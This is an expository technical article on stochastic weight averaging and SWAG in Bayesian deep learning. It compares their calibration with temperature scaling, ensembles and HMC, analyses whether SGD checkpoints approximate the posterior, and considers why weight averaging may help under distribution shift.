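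SWAG requires extra computation for every prediction. With 30 draws, each new input has to go through 30 networks, compared with one for SWA and five for a deep ensemble of five. SWAG needs only one training run, though, while a deep ensemble needs one for each network. Maddox and colleagues therefore recommend SWAG where training time is limited but prediction can be slow, as with some medical images.

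K seems to matter little for accuracy. Maddox and colleagues obtained similar accuracy with K = 20 and K = 140 using a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100. The learning rate matters more, because it sets the spread of the checkpoints and therefore the width of the Gaussian. A badly chosen rate makes SWAG's predictions over- or underconfident even when its mean is good. Jordahn and colleagues chose the rate by validation score and found that this took a lot of compute, since every candidate rate requires another collection phase.

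SWAG also needs enough data. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) fitted it 50 times to small samples from each of several regression datasets and counted a run as failed if the loss became undefined or SWAG collected fewer than two checkpoints. Depending on the dataset, 58% to 88% of runs succeeded with 30 training examples, and at least 94% succeeded with 200. On small samples, the gradients are so noisy that SGD may wander instead of staying near a minimum, which makes the Gaussian too wide.

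### Temperature scaling, the cheap rival

If a network's only fault is that it is too confident, there is a simpler remedy than SWAG. A classifier first computes a raw score s_y for each label and then converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant T before the conversion:

p(y) = exp(s_y/T) / Σⱼ exp(s_j/T)

A T above 1 lowers the confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Practitioners choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out labelled examples. *Unsupervised Temperature Scaling* (2019) points out that fitting only one number carries little risk of overfitting. More flexible versions fit a factor for each label or a whole matrix, but the matrix version can overfit when there are many labels, according to *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023). Guo and colleagues found that a single T was often the most effective of the methods they compared.

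Fruit classifier A from the first section was 99% confident on three photographs and 95% confident on two others, and it got one of those two wrong. Fitting T to these five photographs gives a best value of about 2.3, though in practice one would fit it to different photographs. The confidences fall to 88% and 78%, and the mean NLL falls from 0.615 to 0.430. Accuracy remains 80%.

Classifier B, which was 90% confident on the three clear photographs and 65% confident on the two doubtful ones, is still better, with an NLL of 0.359. No temperature can turn A into B, because lowering A's 95% to 65% would also lower its 99% to 72%. SWAG is more selective, at least in principle, because averaging the drawn networks' predictions reduces confidence most on photographs where the networks disagree.

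### Results on held-out data

Maddox and colleagues compared ordinary SGD, SWA, SWA with temperature scaling and SWAG on test images from the same source as the training images. The CIFAR networks trained for 300 epochs, with one checkpoint per epoch after epoch 160. The ImageNet networks were pretrained and ran for ten more epochs, with four checkpoints per epoch. NLL results (lower is better):

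| Network and data | SGD | SWA | SWA + temperature | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.3285 | 0.2621 | 0.2481 | 0.2016 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 0.1814 | 0.1450 | 0.1347 | 0.1232 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.1294 | 0.1075 | 0.1064 | 0.1122 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 1.7308 | 1.2780 | 1.0386 | 0.9480 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.9465 | 0.7370 | 0.6770 | 0.6595 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.7958 | 0.6684 | 0.6134 | 0.6078 |
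| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 0.9094 | 0.8655 | 0.8359 | 0.8303 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.8716 | 0.8682 | 0.8226 | 0.8205 |

ECE in percentage points, with 20 bins:

| Network and data | SGD | SWA | SWA + temperature | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 4.83 | 4.08 | 3.66 | 1.58 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 2.55 | 2.03 | 1.72 | 0.53 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 1.66 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
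| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 18.70 | 15.14 | 2.91 | 3.95 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 10.12 | 7.00 | 1.75 | 5.87 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 4.79 | 6.84 | 2.20 | 1.13 |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 5.45 | 5.09 | 1.90 | 2.04 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 4.78 | 6.05 | 1.83 | 2.79 |

SWAG has lower NLL and ECE than SWA in the same seven of the eight settings. Accuracy hardly changes. SWAG is slightly less accurate than SWA in six settings, and the differences range from a loss of 0.29 points (PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100) to a gain of 0.47 points (VGG-16 on CIFAR-100). So SWAG's accuracy gain over SGD comes from the SWA mean, and sampling mainly improves the confidence estimates.

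Averaging weights alone sometimes makes calibration worse. For Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-152 on ImageNet, SWA is more accurate than SGD but has a higher ECE. SWAG corrects this in both cases. Morales-Brotons and colleagues later found that an EMA of the same Wide ResNet was also more accurate than SGD but had a higher ECE.

The exception to SWAG's gains is Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, where its NLL is worse than SWA's (0.1122 versus 0.1075) by several times the variation between runs. SWA was already well calibrated there, with an ECE below one point, so sampling probably had little to correct and only added noise. SWAG-Diagonal did better than full SWAG in that setting, with an NLL of 0.1077 and an ECE of 0.47, but full SWAG has the lower NLL in the other seven settings.

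Temperature scaling comes close to SWAG with a small fraction of the computation at prediction time. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it achieves between 73% and 96% of SWAG's reduction in NLL relative to SWA, and it has the lower ECE in five of the eight settings. SWAG is far ahead only on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 and PreResNet-164. Maddox and colleagues argue that temperature scaling requires labelled validation data, whereas SWAG doesn't, and that temperature scaling failed when they moved from CIFAR-10 to a different set of photographs. However, tuning SWAG's learning rate also takes validation data, which reduces the first advantage. Jordahn and colleagues describe that tuning as a form of calibration.

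### Comparing methods at their best temperature

The tables also leave out SWAG with temperature scaling. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) argue that NLL should be compared only after every method is given its best temperature, because otherwise the ranking can be arbitrary. For each of five random splits of the test set into halves, they fitted the temperature on one half and scored the other, then swapped the halves. With temperatures fitted this way, SWAG and other Bayesian methods had a much smaller lead over ordinary networks.

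Ashukha and colleagues also asked how many separately trained networks a deep ensemble needs to match each method. SWAG did better than dropout and two other methods that build their distribution around a single solution, but it levelled off as the number of draws grew. Methods that visited several basins kept improving on CIFAR. They conclude that many popular methods average dozens of networks to match a handful of independently trained ones.

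This affects a comparison in the original paper. For PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues found that SWAG's NLL of 0.6595 beat that of a deep ensemble of three networks (0.6922) and nearly matched that of an ensemble of five (0.6478). But the ensemble of three was more accurate, at 82.1% against 79.9% for SWAG. SWAG had the better NLL because its confidence was better calibrated, and temperature scaling might have fixed the ensemble's calibration.

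A simpler alternative is to average the checkpoints' predictions without fitting a Gaussian. With VGG-16, this gave a lower (better) NLL than SWAG on both datasets (0.8979 against 0.9480 on CIFAR-100). With the two larger networks it did worse than SWAG, and for Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 the NLL was 0.7655 against SWAG's 0.6078. Fitting a Gaussian therefore improves on this simpler method for some networks, but the experiments don't show why the size or design of the network should matter.

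### Later tests

Jordahn and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SST-2 and a dataset of molecular properties, training every network from 30 starting points. They ranked five single-run methods from 1 (best) to 5. SWAG had an average rank of 1.4 on log-likelihood, compared with 3.5 for SWA and 4.6 for the ordinary network. SWAG also came first on accuracy, with 1.6, and second on ECE, with 2.2, behind a more elaborate approximation of the last layer's posterior. These results, obtained with a learning rate tuned for each task, support the original ones.

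Sampling adds much less in a recent study of sleep recordings from mice. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, trained two kinds of network to label each four-second window as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They built SWA and SWAG from the same SGD trajectory, so only the sampling differs. NLL on held-out mice from the training source, averaged over five runs, was:

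| Network | Ordinary training | With temperature scaling | SWA | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep | 0.186 | 0.185 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| CNN-GRU | 0.161 | 0.157 | 0.135 | 0.137 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from averaging the weights, and the differences between SWA and SWAG are well within measurement uncertainty. Temperature scaling also did little for the ordinary networks, which suggests that they weren't uniformly overconfident on this data, unlike VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, which had an ECE of almost 19 points. SWAG's 30 runs per input improve results very little on ordinary test data when a network's confidence is already about right.

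## Is the spread of the checkpoints really a posterior?

SWAG averages the predictions of networks drawn from its Gaussian as if that Gaussian were the posterior. But the width of the Gaussian depends on the learning rate and the batch size, neither of which appears in Bayes' rule. Mandt and colleagues worked out the conditions under which the distribution of weights that SGD produces matches the posterior. Deep networks violate several of these conditions, although SWAG's Gaussian seems to follow the shape of the loss in a few directions.

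### From single steps to a Gaussian cloud

The first section gave the variance of the cloud for one weight. With d weights, the curvature and the gradient noise become d × d matrices. Mandt and colleagues place the minimum at θ = 0 and make four assumptions about SGD near it:

1. The random error in each batch gradient is Gaussian with covariance C/S. As before, S is the batch size, and C is now the covariance of the gradient from one training example to the next.
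2. C is the same everywhere in the region that SGD visits.
3. The learning rate η is so small that a continuous path approximates the separate steps well.
4. The loss is quadratic, L(θ) = ½ θᵀAθ, and curves upwards in every direction. A is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

SGD then behaves like an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a particle on a spring that random kicks keep pushing around:

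dθ = −ηAθ dt + (η/√S) C^½ dW

Time t counts training steps, and dW is independent Gaussian noise. The first term pulls the weights back towards the minimum, and the second scatters them.

One can find the width of the resulting cloud from a single step. The step multiplies the weights by (I − ηA), where I is the identity matrix, and adds noise with covariance (η²/S)C. If the weights have covariance Σ before the step, their covariance after it is

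(I − ηA) Σ (I − ηA) + (η²/S) C

Once the cloud has settled, this must equal Σ again. Multiplying out, dividing by η and dropping the term ηAΣA, which is negligible for small η, leaves

AΣ + ΣA = (η/S) C

With one weight, this gives the earlier formula, ηC/(2SA).

### When the cloud matches the posterior

For the comparison, L has to be the average loss per training example, with the prior included as a penalty. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−N L(θ)), where N is the number of training examples. Near the minimum this is a Gaussian with covariance A⁻¹/N. It is wide in flat directions, where many settings of θ fit the data about equally well, and it narrows as N grows.

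Suppose the gradient noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction, so that C = cI for some number c. The equation for the cloud then has the solution

Σ = (ηc/2S) A⁻¹

This has the same shape as the posterior, and the sizes agree if η = 2S/(Nc). Since the trace tr(C), the sum of the diagonal entries of C, is dc in this case, one can also write the matching rate as

η* = 2 (S/N) · d/tr(C)

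Mandt and colleagues show that even when the noise isn't isotropic, η* is the constant rate that best matches the cloud to the posterior, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. But with such noise, even the best match may be poor.

In the toy model, the cloud and the posterior can easily differ in size. Suppose there are 100 training examples, half with their lowest loss at 1 and half at 3, and a flat prior. The posterior variance is 1/100 = 0.01, and η* is 0.02. At the learning rate of 0.1 used earlier, the cloud's variance is about 0.05, five times too large. With 10,000 examples in the same proportions, the posterior variance falls to 0.0001, but the cloud's variance stays the same.

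Conversely, Σ is proportional to η/S, as in the one-weight formula, so doubling the learning rate doubles Σ even though the data, and therefore the posterior, stay the same. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, also widens the cloud. With the common fraction of 0.9, the variance is ten times that of plain SGD at the same learning rate. None of these settings changes the shape of the cloud, so in this theory tuning any of them could correct its size.

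The theory works well on simple models. Mandt and colleagues ran SGD on a linear regression for wine quality, and the measured covariance of the weights closely matched the prediction. With tuned settings, they also brought the distribution of the weights close to the exact posterior for linear and logistic regression. Both models have a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which deep networks do not.

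### Noise that follows the curvature

Tuning the learning rate can't help if the cloud of checkpoints has the wrong shape. Huang and colleagues argue that C is approximately equal to A for a classifier close to a well-fitted minimum.

A classifier with two labels shows why this might happen. Suppose it gives "apple" a probability p. The curvature of the loss with respect to the classifier's raw score is p(1 − p). The squared gradient is (1 − p)² if the label is "apple" and p² if it is not. If apples turn up as often as the classifier expects, the average squared gradient is

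p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

which equals the curvature. Steep directions therefore also have more noise. Setting C = A in the equation for the cloud gives

Σ = (η/2S) I

The stronger pull and the stronger noise cancel exactly, so the checkpoints spread equally in every direction and their spread contains no information about curvature. The same happens whenever C is proportional to A.

Maddox and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with the loss (x + y)² + 0.05 (x − y)², a narrow valley with curvature 4 across it and 0.2 along it. They ran SGD with isotropic noise and obtained the correct Gaussian. The table gives the variances in this valley for isotropic noise and for noise with C = A, both at learning rate η*. All variances are multiplied by N.

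| Direction | Curvature | Posterior | Cloud if C = I | Cloud if C = A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the valley | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Along the valley | 0.2 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.48 |

With C = A, the variance is about twice as large as it should be across the valley and ten times too small along it. A higher learning rate would correct the variance along the valley but make the variance across it even larger.

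The flattest directions pose another problem because SGD moves slowly along them. In a direction with curvature λ, the effect of the starting point takes roughly 1/(ηλ) steps to fade, where η is the learning rate. For η = 0.05 and λ = 0.0001, that is 200,000 steps, or more than 500 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR training images in batches of 128. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, the weights hardly move in such directions during the run, yet the posterior is widest there.

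They derive the claim that C is close to A but do not measure it, and one step of the derivation is loose. They show that the difference between the two matrices vanishes as the fit improves, but the matrices themselves shrink too. For example, if a two-label network gives every correct training label a probability of 99%, the curvature is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which is 99 times the squared gradient of 0.01² = 0.0001. But if this ratio is similar for all training examples, C is still roughly proportional to A, and the cloud is still round.

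One possible repair is to replace the learning rate with the matrix (2S/N) C⁻¹. Mandt and colleagues prove that this makes the cloud of checkpoints equal to the posterior for any C that has noise in every direction, provided the four assumptions hold. But storing a d × d matrix is impractical for a large network, and using only its diagonal loses the guarantee.

The other repair is to average the weights over a long stretch of steps. The covariance of this average is proportional to A⁻¹CA⁻¹, which becomes A⁻¹ when C = A. The averages then have the posterior's shape even though the weights at individual steps do not. Mandt and colleagues propose a sampler based on this idea. Under their assumptions, it can produce one effectively independent draw per pass through the data, which is the best any method based on batch gradients can do. SWAG also collects weights about once per pass, but it uses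 individual checkpoints instead of averages. Maddox and colleagues tried estimating the covariance from averages over blocks of steps and saw no improvement.

### Tests on deep networks

Maddox and colleagues tested the theory by estimating tr(C) while training VGG-16 and PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, then computing η* from it. The predicted learning rate was about 4, while the rate used in practice was roughly 0.1. When they accounted for momentum, even the lowest predictions were between 1 and 3.

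A learning rate of η = 4 is too large to sample with, because plain SGD diverges in any direction with a curvature above 0.5, where each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. If the formula still applied, a learning rate of 0.1 would make the variance of the checkpoints 40 times too small.

The problem is probably d, the number of weights. Maddox and colleagues suspect that the gradient noise occupies far fewer than d directions and suggest counting only the effective ones. If one direction in 40 were effective, the predicted rate would fall from 4 to 0.1. But in a direction without noise, SGD settles to a single value while the posterior still has some width, so the checkpoints can't represent the posterior's spread there.

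They found better support for the assumption that C stays constant, since tr(C) hardly changed during the constant-rate phase. But tr(C) measures only the total amount of noise, which could still have shifted between directions.

The assumption of a quadratic bowl failed for a PreResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-100, where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 3,580 and the smallest was −272. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one principal direction, so a negative value means that the loss curves downwards in that direction and the network isn't at a minimum. The formula for the cloud would then give an impossible negative variance along it. The Gaussian approximation of the posterior also fails, because exp(−N L) would grow without limit along it.

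Maddox and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found directions in which the loss is completely flat. They therefore expect the full posterior to be far from Gaussian even with unlimited data, with connected regions of good solutions and almost no probability around them. SWAG can at best describe a small part of such a distribution.

### What the Gaussian does capture

The evidence is more favourable within the directions that SGD explored. For PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues plotted the training loss, including the weight-decay penalty, as they moved away from the SWA mean along each principal direction of SWAG's covariance. The loss rose more slowly in directions where SWAG's variance was larger. In planes spanned by pairs of these directions, the loss contours also lined up with SWAG's Gaussian. Plots for other networks, including VGG-16, looked similar.

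If C were exactly proportional to A and every direction had settled, this relation would not appear. The plots are therefore some evidence against the worst case, at least in the directions they cover. But slow drift along flat directions could also produce the pattern, by widening the Gaussian there without the weights ever settling into a stationary distribution.

SWAG-Diagonal had almost no variance in the same directions. Suppose a million weights all rise and fall together by about 0.001. Each weight has a variance of 10⁻⁶, but the variance along their common direction is 1. Treating the weights as independent gives a variance of 10⁻⁶ in that direction, so the stored deviations are essential for capturing the larger variance.

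Those deviations span very little of weight space. For a network with 10 million weights and K = 20, a random direction has on average two millionths of its squared length in the subspace they span. The diagonal term adds some variance elsewhere, but Maddox and colleagues expect this variance to be too small in most directions, though they did not measure it.

The missing directions may matter less than we would expect from their number. Maddox and colleagues cite evidence that SGD moves mainly in the steepest directions of the loss, where small changes in the weights have a large effect on predictions. Moving the weights in a flat direction barely changes the predictions on the training data, so leaving that direction out may make little difference on similar data. On inputs unlike the training data, the same change in weights could have a much larger effect.

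### Comparing predictions with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Good test scores can't show that a distribution is close to the posterior. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compares methods on predicting deaths in intensive care from hospital records. SWAG had an NLL of 0.359 on held-out patients, better than the 0.433 of the paper's low-rank Bayesian method. An ordinary network, which has no distribution over weights, did better than both, with an NLL of 0.284.

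A more direct test compares each method's predictions with those of samples from the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can produce such samples, at great expense. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on the surface U(θ) = −ln p(θ|D), which is lowest where the posterior is highest:

1. Give the ball a random velocity v.
2. Let it roll without friction for a while, computing its path in many small steps with gradients from the whole training set.
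3. Compare the total energy E = U(θ) + ½|v|² at the start and end of the path. Accept the new position with probability min(1, exp(E_start − E_end)), and otherwise count the old one again.
4. Repeat with a new random velocity.

A frictionless ball conserves energy, so any change in E comes from errors in computing the path. If E rises by 0.1, for example, HMC accepts the new position with a probability of about 90%. The unknown constant p(D) cancels when HMC compares the two energies. In the long run, HMC visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The step size, unlike the learning rate of constant-rate SGD, affects how quickly this happens but not the distribution.

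Seligmann and colleagues used HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues had published in 2021 for a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the averaged predictions of these samples with those of several cheaper methods, both on the ordinary test images and on versions with noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts at three levels of severity. Their measure was the total variation between two predictions:

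TV = ½ Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|

Total variation ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. If HMC gives "apple" 70% and "pear" 30%, and another method gives 90% and 10%, the total variation is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

In this test, SWAG, which samples weights within a single basin, gave predictions closer to HMC's than a deep ensemble, which uses isolated points from several basins. MultiSWAG's predictions were closer still. Only an ensemble of models trained with iVON, which learns a variance for each weight during training, did slightly better than MultiSWAG. The MAP solution was furthest from HMC at every level of corruption. These results qualify Wilson and Izmailov's argument that deep ensembles are often good approximations to the Bayesian model average.

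The test compares predictions, and Seligmann and colleagues caution that it doesn't support firm conclusions about the weights. Very different distributions over weights can lead to similar predictions. Total variation also depends on confidence, so a method can move closer to HMC simply by lowering its confidence the right amount.

The HMC samples may be a poor standard. Seligmann and colleagues mention a criticism that separate HMC runs, or chains, gave predictions that differed too much for the samples to represent the posterior faithfully. If each chain had explored the whole posterior, the chains' averaged predictions would be nearly the same. The differences suggest that each chain covered only part of the posterior. If so, SWAG's closeness to the samples is weaker evidence that it resembles the full posterior. Even perfect agreement with HMC wouldn't guarantee accurate predictions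 on shifted data, since HMC can do badly under covariate shift.

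## Why might averaging help on data unlike the training data?

Averaging could help on shifted data even if the checkpoints are poor samples from the posterior. Researchers have proposed that the averaged weights may lie in a flatter part of the basin, imitate an ensemble, or contain less of the random variation of a single training run. The last explanation best fits the evidence on new image styles. It also implies that averaging can't correct an error that all the checkpoints share.

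### The middle of a flat basin

The same weights have a different loss on each dataset, so the loss surface changes with the data. If the surface for new data has the same shape as the training surface but is slightly shifted, weights near the edge of the training basin may have a high loss on the new data, while weights in the middle still have a low one.

Suppose a network has one weight, and its training loss is zero when that weight is between −1 and 1. Outside this range, the loss is ten times the squared distance to the nearest edge. On new data, this zero-loss basin shifts 0.3 to the left, so it runs from −1.3 to 0.7. A network at 0.9 is now 0.2 outside the basin and has a loss of 0.4, while a network at 0 still has a loss of zero. But a shift of 1.5 would leave the network at 0 outside the basin too, so the argument only works for shifts that are small compared with the basin.

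SGD is unlikely to reach the centre by itself. If a million weights fluctuate independently around the centre with equal variance, the checkpoints' squared distances from it typically differ from their average by only about 0.14%. Nearly all the checkpoints therefore lie close to the surface of a sphere, and their mean lies inside it. Izmailov and colleagues use this geometry to explain why averaging reaches points that SGD does not.

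"Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization" tested for flatness with a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100. The paper measured training loss and test error while moving in ten random directions from the SWA weights and from the weights of a network trained normally with SGD. Raising the test error by a given amount required moving much further from the SWA weights, even though the SGD network started with a slightly lower training loss.

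Random directions can miss the ones that matter, however. Every random direction from the SGD network increased its test error, whereas moving towards the SWA weights reduced it. Izmailov and colleagues therefore also examined the line through the two solutions:

w(t) = t · w_SGD + (1 − t) · w_SWA

The SGD weights were near the edge of a wide, flat region, close to a steep rise in training loss. The SWA weights were nearer the middle. Training loss and test error were lowest at clearly different points on the line. VGG-16 gave similar results.

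These test images came from the same source as the training images. A new image style could move the loss surface much further, or change its shape, so the plots alone can't show that a central position helps under distribution shift.

### Changing sharpness without changing the network

Flatter solutions don't always perform better, even on ordinary test data. Izmailov and colleagues mention Entropy-SGD, a training method designed to find wide valleys. Its solutions were wider than SGD's, but their test performance was only comparable.

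Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2017, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*: rescaling the weights can change a network's sharpness without changing the function it computes. In the apple classifier σ(a·b·x), for example, the weights (2, 2) and (20, 0.2) have the same product and so give the same predictions for every input. At a minimum, the largest curvature of the loss is

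k (a² + b²)

where k is the curvature with respect to the product. This gives 8k for the first pair of weights and about 400k for the second. The second network is 50 times as sharp but is equally accurate on any data, shifted or not.

Many deep networks also allow some weights to be rescaled without changing the output. A ReLU unit passes positive signals on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output the same.

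The objection is strongest when two networks have weights of very different sizes. The SWA and SGD solutions started from the same partly trained network, so a large difference in scale is unlikely, but the random-direction test used steps of equal length for both and did not correct for any difference. The steep rise in loss on one side of the SGD weights is harder to dismiss, because the comparison is with the much slower rise on the other side of the same network.

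### Flatter networks aren't always more accurate

If flatness were the main reason that averaging works, a method that seeks flatness directly should do at least as well. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this by reducing the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights θ.
2. Move uphill to θ + ρ g/|g|, which approximates the worst nearby point.
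3. Compute the gradient there and use it to update θ.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) requires two gradient computations per step instead of one. Kaddour, Silva and colleagues compared SAM with SWA in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022), using 42 combinations of task and model across images, language and graphs. For SWA, they averaged checkpoints from the ordinary training run once per epoch and used validation data to decide when to start averaging.

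They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, taking the median over training batches. Lower values mean flatter solutions:

| Task | Ordinary training | SWA | SAM | Averaged SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
| Graph network, summarising Python code | 16.65 | 16.79 | 11.31 | 9.96 |

The CIFAR-100 results fit the flatness explanation. SWA raised accuracy by 1.62 points, SAM by 1.82 and averaged SAM by 2.24, and the flatness of their solutions increased in the same order. The results on the code task do not fit this explanation. SWA's solution was no flatter than that of ordinary training, yet SWA raised the scores of the two networks tested by 0.73 and 0.83 points. SAM found a flatter solution but raised them by only 0.36 and 0.57 points.

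SWA also failed to help on many tasks. It clearly improved only one of ten language results, question answering on TriviaQA (by 0.40 points), and lowered four. Vision transformers lost 0.04 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 on CIFAR-100. SWA did better on graphs, improving ten of twelve results by up to 1.90 points. Kaddour and colleagues did not raise the learning rate for SWA in these comparisons, so the checkpoints may have been too similar for averaging to have much effect, and the results could understate its benefits.

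Kaddour and colleagues examined one case where SWA hurt performance, lowering the score of a graph network that predicts protein functions by 0.17 points. On the line between the ordinary and averaged solutions, low training loss bore little relation to low test loss. When this happens, the middle of the training basin is no better a choice than other points in it. Distribution shift could have the same effect, although they did not test on new domains.

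Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested flatness under distribution shift using OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles. They trained on clip art, product pictures and photographs, and tested on artistic images. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) found weights about as flat as the average of checkpoints from one ordinary run, but their accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 65.0% for the average and 62.9% for ordinary training without averaging. Averaging checkpoints from a SAM run gave still flatter weights but lower accuracy than averaging those from an ordinary run.

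They also criticise the theory that Cha and colleagues used to justify SWAD, the averaging method for new image domains. It limits the error on new data by a sum of three terms:

error on new data ≤ ½ Div + worst training error within distance γ + a term for the limited training data

Here ½ Div, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between a set's probability in the training data and its probability in the new data. A flatter solution lowers only the middle term, and by the same amount whether the shift is large, small or absent. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect averaging to help more on shifted data than on unshifted data. If nearly all the new inputs have features that never occur in training, ½ Div is close to 1. The right-hand side can then exceed 1, which makes the bound uninformative because no error rate can be higher than 1.

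### An ensemble in one network

SWA may also help because it approximates an ensemble of the checkpoints. As the first section explained, the two differ only at second order in the checkpoints' deviations from their mean. To find the size of the gap, let f(w) be the network's output for some input, and write each of n checkpoints as wᵢ = w̄ + Δᵢ, where w̄ is their mean. A Taylor expansion gives

f(wᵢ) ≈ f(w̄) + ∇f(w̄) · Δᵢ + ½ Δᵢᵀ F Δᵢ

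where F is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Averaging both sides over the checkpoints cancels the middle term on the right and leaves

mean of f(wᵢ) − f(w̄) ≈ (1/2n) Σᵢ Δᵢᵀ F Δᵢ

Halving all the deviations divides this gap by about four, but only halves the difference between two checkpoints' predictions.

For example, take a classifier that gives "apple" a probability of σ(w) for some photograph, where w is its only weight:

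| Two checkpoints | Their predictions | Mean prediction | Prediction of the mean weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 and w = 3 | 73.1% and 95.3% | 84.2% | 88.1% | 3.9 points |
| w = 1.5 and w = 2.5 | 81.8% and 92.4% | 87.1% | 88.1% | 1.0 point |

The mean weight gives the more confident prediction in both cases.

The gap can be larger on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the camera's training data included no fruit in netting, so training did little to determine the weights that respond to netting. For an apple in a net, one checkpoint might have a raw score of 3 and another a score of −1. Their predictions are 95% and 27%, with a mean of 61%. If the score is proportional to the weights, the mean weights give a score of 1, or a probability of 73%. Both methods give the same label, but averaging the weights loses some of the ensemble's uncertainty.

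Izmailov and colleagues measured the gap between the weight average and the ensemble on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images. The class probabilities of the two differed by a Euclidean distance of 0.079, compared with an average of 0.126 between consecutive checkpoints. If the checkpoints' predictions scatter independently, a single checkpoint would be about 0.126/√2 = 0.089 from the ensemble. By this estimate, the weight average's probabilities are only slightly closer to the ensemble's than a single checkpoint's are, even though the weight average and the ensemble agree on 95% of the labels.

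On shifted data, averaging weights also gives accuracy close to that of averaging predictions. Ramé and colleagues combined two to nine sets of weights and tested them on the artistic images in OfficeHome. Averaging the weights was slightly but consistently more accurate than averaging the predictions. This comparison doesn't cover confidence, and resembling an ensemble helps only if the ensemble does better than a single model on shifted data.

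### How much variation averaging removes

Ramé and colleagues explain why it might. They imagine repeating the whole training process many times, with different training samples, batch orders and settings. For a given input x, let f̄(x) be the mean prediction over all these repetitions. Three quantities then describe the errors:

- bias = y − f̄(x), the difference between the true value and the mean prediction;
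- var, the variance of one network's prediction around f̄(x);
- cov, the covariance between the predictions of two networks in the average.

The mean of M predictions has variance (1/M²)(M · var + M(M − 1) · cov), because M terms pair a network with itself and M(M − 1) terms pair two different networks. Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of an ensemble. Averaging weights instead adds the Taylor gap:

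expected error = bias² + var/M + ((M − 1)/M) · cov + O(Δ²)

The equation applies to each input, and we then average it over the new data. The last term, which Ramé and colleagues call locality, is small if the weights are close together. Δ is the largest distance from any of these weights to their mean.

If var = 1 and M = 10, a covariance of 0.8 makes the variance and covariance terms add up to 0.1 + 0.72 = 0.82. With a covariance of 0.2, they add up to 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28. Adding more networks helps less and less:

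| Networks averaged | Sum if cov = 0.8 | Sum if cov = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

The sum cannot fall below the covariance. Neighbouring checkpoints have high covariance because they share a starting point, training data, settings and most of their training history. If one checkpoint makes an unusual error on a new kind of image, the next probably makes it too. Networks from separate runs have less in common, so averaging them cancels more of their errors.

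The formula assumes that all the networks come from the same distribution, but a later checkpoint has had more training than an earlier one. Ramé and colleagues avoid this problem by numbering the checkpoints in random order, which doesn't change the average.

The variance matters more under diversity shift. If the training photographs contain no netting, training barely constrains how the camera responds to it, so different runs may produce cameras that respond differently. Ramé and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks with a fixed starting point, the variance grows with a measure of the distance between the training and test inputs. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including that different training examples are not very similar to one another.

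Correlation shift mainly increases the bias. In the sticker example, nearly every training run learns to rely on the colour, so after the swap the networks make the same mistake, and averaging them doesn't remove it. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this limit on Colored MNIST.

In the same analysis, diversity shift can increase bias as well as variance, because some inputs fall outside the range of the training data. If the networks from every run treat netting as the skin of a pear, they all make the same error and averaging won't remove it. Starting from a network pretrained on a broad collection of images may reduce this error, but that benefit comes from the pretraining rather than the averaging.

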